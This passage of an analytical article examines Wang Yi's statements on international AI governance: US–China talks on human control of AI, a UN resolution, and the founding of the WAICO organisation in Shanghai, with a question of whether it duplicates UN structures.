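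A spokesperson now repeated the old complaints. On 16 November, the day of the new chip rules, a reporter asked Mao Ning about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries, and she answered that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Three days later, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The leaders got on well, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved.

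After returning, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. It would also cover military AI, the largest omission from Wang's own statements on human control. So far, the only evidence for it is Bessent's statement. Xinhua's report of the meeting says that Xi spoke about human control in general, and it does not mention armed forces.

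Wang did not confirm it either. Xinhua's *王毅介绍亚太经合组织第三十三次领导人非正式会议及相关活动成果* (2026) gives a long account of the press conference he held in Shenzhen on the evening of the summit. He covered the meeting between Xi and Trump in one sentence, without mentioning AI. He did discuss AI as a matter for the whole region, praising an APEC statement on using new technologies to create good jobs, improve public services and build digital infrastructure. He presented AI to this wider audience as a source of growth and did not mention human control, which had been central to his remarks to Thornton and Friedman.

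### Is this a "G2"?

At the March 2026 press conference, an NBC reporter asked Wang whether China would accept a "G2", a world run by China and the United States. Wang said no, because there were more than 190 countries and China did not accept "the logic that the world can be run by major countries". He told China Daily at the same session that all countries should make international rules, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

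Seven months later he wanted two countries to discuss rules for the whole world. He would probably defend this by distinguishing, as he had in the NBC answer, between large countries' responsibilities and their right to make decisions. He said then that major countries have more resources and capabilities, so they should shoulder more responsibility and set an example by keeping the rules. He said nearly the same in Shenzhen, when a reporter asked about the first three-way meeting of the Chinese, Russian and American presidents. On this view, the two countries with the most advanced AI have a special duty to make it safe but no special right to govern it.

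The distinction is reasonable, but it applies more easily to the incident channel than to joint rule-making. Nigeria loses nothing if China can warn the United States about a runaway system, and may be safer for it. As for the rules, "discuss" is weaker than "decide", and the two governments could take a shared draft to the UN, where they backed each other's AI resolutions in 2024, and let other countries change it. But in Xinhua's account of the October meeting, Wang did not say who would adopt the rules, or where.

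Wang's two positions are therefore consistent only if other countries can amend or refuse what China and the United States propose, and he did not say whether they could. If they can only sign, the result is a G2 for AI, whatever the two countries call it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows how easily that can happen. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, and the other negotiators won some changes but not to the basic bargain, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred the rest from acquiring them. China was one of the five, but it still denounced the treaty as a superpower scheme and did not join until 1992.

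## What did the ministry do after he spoke, and when did he leave AI out?

When Wang has promised a specific diplomatic step on AI, the ministry has usually taken it within months. How much he talks about AI predicts the ministry's actions much less reliably. He left AI out of his two big set-piece appearances in early 2026, but that July he signed a treaty creating an international organisation for AI.

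### The resolution and the action plan

In March 2024 Wang told reporters that China would submit a draft resolution on AI capacity-building to the UN General Assembly "in due course". The Assembly adopted it that July, with 143 co-sponsors by Wang's count. In a later speech, the UN Secretary-General called it the Assembly's first resolution on the subject and noted that it passed by consensus (Guterres, 2026, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*).

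Four months is fast for the UN, so Chinese diplomats had probably started on the text before Wang mentioned it. His promise is therefore a good sign of what the ministry was doing, but weak evidence that his remarks set its direction. The resolution also required little of governments, since General Assembly resolutions on such subjects aren't binding and a country can co-sponsor one without giving anything up.

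The September 2024 action plan is harder to assess. China and Zambia launched the group of friends for AI capacity-building in New York that December. This group is easy to confuse with the Group of Friends of Global Governance, a separate Chinese-led coalition that more than 60 countries had joined by June 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 17, 2026* (2026).

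There seems to be no public count of how many of the ten workshops China promised to hold by the end of 2025 took place. At his March 2025 press conference, Wang cited the release of the plan itself as one of China's achievements, according to the foreign ministry's transcript. The ministry has given a training figure for a broader development programme, with Lin Jian's summary of Wang's remarks in June 2026 listing 80,000 places. The lack of a figure for the AI workshops is therefore a little suspicious, although several agencies may have run them under different names.

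Xi has since set a new target of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, Associated Press). The target would be easier to trust if China had published an account of the ten workshops. Chatham House wrote in March 2025 that it remained unclear how Beijing would turn its words into action. Since then, China's practical help on AI has been harder to see than its diplomacy.

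### The June press conference and the July treaty

On 17 June 2026 Wang presented a government white paper on global governance to reporters in Beijing and warned that the system was at a "critical crossroads", according to the South China Morning Post. He said China would work with other countries to explore new ways to govern AI and was speeding up preparations for WAICO, according to China SCIO's *China outlines next steps for advancing Global Governance Initiative* (2026), a release from the government's information office.

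When a reporter asked about AI governance, however, the answer came from Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Zhou repeated China's support for the UN as the main channel and spoke of regular training programmes for developing countries. An economic official also handled the detail in the dialogue with the United States.

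A month later, on 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty in Shanghai, with Wang signing for China. It creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai and commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the other signatories, and its wording implies that China is one of the 29. Ng and Chan write that 29 countries signed "with China", which would make 30. Xinhua's count is more likely to be right because China organised the ceremony.

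WAICO's powers are much less clear than its purposes. The Chinese accounts of the agreement do not cover how members will vote, who will fund the organisation, or whether it can impose binding rules on its members or carry out inspections. They describe the signatories as founding members, but treaties of this kind often take effect only after enough governments have ratified them. It is too early to treat WAICO as a regulator, or even to assume that it is already operating.

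The agreement's wording suggests that Wang's own remarks mattered. According to Xinhua, it aims for AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", which closely follows the three principles he gave in March 2024. Either he supplied the outline of the treaty's aims, or he and its drafters worked from the same internal text.

### Where AI was missing

Comparing Wang's remarks at two yearly events, the NPC press conference and the Munich Security Conference, shows how much attention he gave AI over time. The Munich conference is a February gathering of political leaders and security officials, where Wang gives a speech and then takes questions from the chairman.

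| Date | Event | Room for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2024 | Munich | Two sentences in the speech |
| 7 March 2024 | NPC: 21 questions, 90 minutes | One full answer |
| 14 February 2025 | Munich | No policy; a joke about DeepSeek |
| 7 March 2025 | NPC: 23 questions, 90 minutes | Part of an answer on technology; a mention in one on Africa |
| 14 February 2026 | Munich | None |
| 8 March 2026 | NPC: 21 questions, 80 minutes | None |

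Wang's first Munich speech, *A Staunch Force for Stability in a Turbulent World* (Wang, 2024), lists AI among several new challenges and says in the next sentence that China supports "establishing an international AI governance institution under the U.N. framework". He said much the same in Beijing less than three weeks later, in March 2024. The Munich speech matters because it was a prepared text, which shows that the strong wording in March was not just the shorthand of a spoken answer. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs kept the sentence about the institution in its readout, *China Will be a Force for Stability in Enhancing Global Governance* (2024). According to the ministry, the questions after the speech covered Ukraine, Taiwan and Xinjiang, among other subjects.

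Wang spoke in Munich in 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's model had caused a sensation. He criticised "small yard, high fence" as a policy that hurts the country behind the fence, but did not connect it to AI. According to the newsletter Pekingnology's transcript, *Wang Yi at Munich Security Conference* (2025), he ended an answer about the United States with some lines of Chinese verse and suggested that the audience might ask DeepSeek to help translate them. The chairman, Christoph Heusgen, wondered aloud about using ChatGPT. Wang did not otherwise mention AI, but three weeks later in Beijing he praised DeepSeek at length.

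Wang's speech *Joining Hands to Set the Ship of History on the Right Course* (2026) is about reforming global governance and does not mention AI. The questions and answers covered Ukraine, the United States, Europe and Asian security, and did not mention AI either, according to The Singju Post's unofficial transcript (2026). This time the ministry issued a separate readout of his answer about Japan, *Wang Yi Reiterates Solemn Position on China-Japan Relations* (2026).

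Three weeks later he held the NPC press conference, which lasted 80 minutes according to the transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (The Star reported 90). AI does not appear in the published English text. It is also absent from the machine-generated transcript of his 26 May remarks to reporters at the UN about strengthening the organisation, in the United Nations' *Upholding the purposes and principles of the UN Charter* (2026).

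### Why he left it out

Nobody asked Wang about AI at the March 2026 press conference, which may be why he left it out. But the ministry probably has a large say in the questions there, so the lack of a question doesn't fully explain the omission. Global Times reporters noticed that Wang particularly welcomed questions from African and Latin American journalists, which shows where he wanted attention to go.

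He also could have brought up AI when reporters asked him about global governance, the coming APEC meeting and China's new five-year plan. He came closest when he promised that APEC would promote "digital, smart and green development". A year earlier he had raised AI without being asked, listing AI industries among the new sources of growth that China would support in Africa. He could also have raised AI in his Munich speech, since no moderator chose its contents.

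More urgent crises explain Wang's omission of AI in Munich better than his omission of it in Beijing. The Munich speech was short, its audience cared most about war, and Wang used part of it to discuss Gaza, Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela. By the time he spoke in Beijing in March, the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, which he called the focal point of the international situation. But he still talked that morning about visa-free travel and the 600,000 calls that his ministry's consular hotline had handled. Two years earlier, he had given a full answer on AI despite the wars in Gaza and Ukraine.

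A third possibility is that Wang leaves AI to other officials. Vice Minister Ma Zhaoxu addressed the governance meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025) and spoke for China at the UN's AI meeting that September. The ministry also has a coordinator for AI affairs, who presumably deals with foreign counterparts on matters that don't need a minister. Xinhua reported that the spokesperson Mao Ning took a press question about AI in early June 2026.

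Delegation extends even to military AI, the largest gap in Wang's own remarks. On 15 June 2026 Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, set out the country's position on the subject at a UN meeting. He called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and said that China gives priority to preventing risks, according to Fudan University (2026).

Delegation explains who attends specialist meetings, but not why Wang would leave AI out of a survey of China's whole foreign policy while his staff were busy with it. Timing may be part of the answer. In March 2026 the ministry was preparing for Trump's visit, and Wang told CNN that the two sides should "remove unnecessary disruptions". He complained about technological decoupling that same morning but blamed only "a certain country". It would have been hard for him to answer fully on AI without attacking the chip controls more directly. WAICO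 was not ready either, and the ministry may have wanted to leave the news for Xi, who announced it in July. This is a guess, but it fits what Wang said better than the idea that he had lost interest.

The ministry took its most ambitious step on AI in the year when Wang did not discuss the subject at either event. Six appearances are a small sample, but they show that how often he brings up AI is a poor measure of the ministry's interest in it. His specific announcements have been much more reliable. The resolution took four months and the treaty took one. In June he promised a forum in Xiong'an for the autumn, and it opened in October.

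### Is WAICO a "parallel structure"?

In March 2026, Wang made a remark that bears on AI, although he didn't mention it. Asked about the Global Governance Initiative, he said that "creating parallel structures outside the U.N." was unpopular and unsustainable, and that exclusive blocs were worse. Four months later he signed the WAICO treaty. In between, the Chinese government used its white paper to urge countries to uphold the UN-centred system "instead of reinventing the wheel". Wang presented that paper at the same press conference where he promoted WAICO.

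In March, he was probably thinking of Washington. A CGTN reporter asked him about the Board of Peace, which the United States had created to deal with Gaza, and he answered that any new mechanism must reinforce the two-state solution and not undermine it. That test is looser than the one in his remark about parallel structures, because it allows new bodies outside the UN as long as they serve a goal the UN has endorsed. He defended BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian political and security group, similarly, saying that both take the UN Charter as their primary guideline.

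WAICO's stated aims meet the looser test. According to the Chinese readout, *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), Wang told Guterres in Shanghai on 17 July that WAICO was created to promote AI that benefits people, help the Global South avoid a new AI divide, and support the UN "in playing its primary role" on AI. Guterres spoke highly of WAICO and said that the UN was ready to support it, according to the same readout.

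Guterres also attended the signing, which was a considerable favour to China, but his speech that day was more careful. He called WAICO the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, then said that every nation needs a seat at the table and that "the table has now been built", referring to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which had first met in Geneva that month. Xinhua quoted his remarks about WAICO and the seats but omitted the sentence about the Global Dialogue, so its readers could easily have thought that by "the table" he meant WAICO.

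Guterres therefore welcomed WAICO without giving it the central role. He had reasons to be polite, since he was a guest and was asking governments to support two UN projects that would do some of the same work. These were a network of centres for AI capacity-building, to which more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated members, and a global fund for AI, for which he was about to make recommendations. The UN's projects will be weaker if China sends its money, experts and computing power through WAICO instead, but if WAICO contributes to them, Wang's account of it will be much more convincing.

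There is little outside analysis so far. George Chen, a partner at The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led framework for AI supply chains. Pax Silica's members include Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India. If Chen is right, WAICO begins to resemble the rival blocs that Wang calls worse than parallel structures. But WAICO is supposed to deal with cooperation and governance rather than supply chains, and Wang says that anyone may join.

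Hasan Muhammad, a columnist in Karachi, is more favourable. In *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026), he argues that unilateral governance is giving way to something more representative. He wrote this for a Chinese state outlet, and his country is a founding member of WAICO, so he is not fully independent. His argument is also weaker than it looks, because although WAICO may represent developing countries better than an American initiative does, the UN already represents all of them.

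WAICO is a parallel structure by the ordinary meaning of Wang's words in March, because it is outside the UN and has its own treaty, members and headquarters. He can defend it only by setting aside what he said then and relying on the looser test, which WAICO has yet to meet in practice. Most of the countries that backed China on AI at the UN have also not joined WAICO so far. By Wang's count, 143 countries co-sponsored China's resolution in New York, but only 29 signed the treaty in Shanghai. Joining an organisation is a bigger step than co-sponsoring a resolution, though, and more countries may follow.
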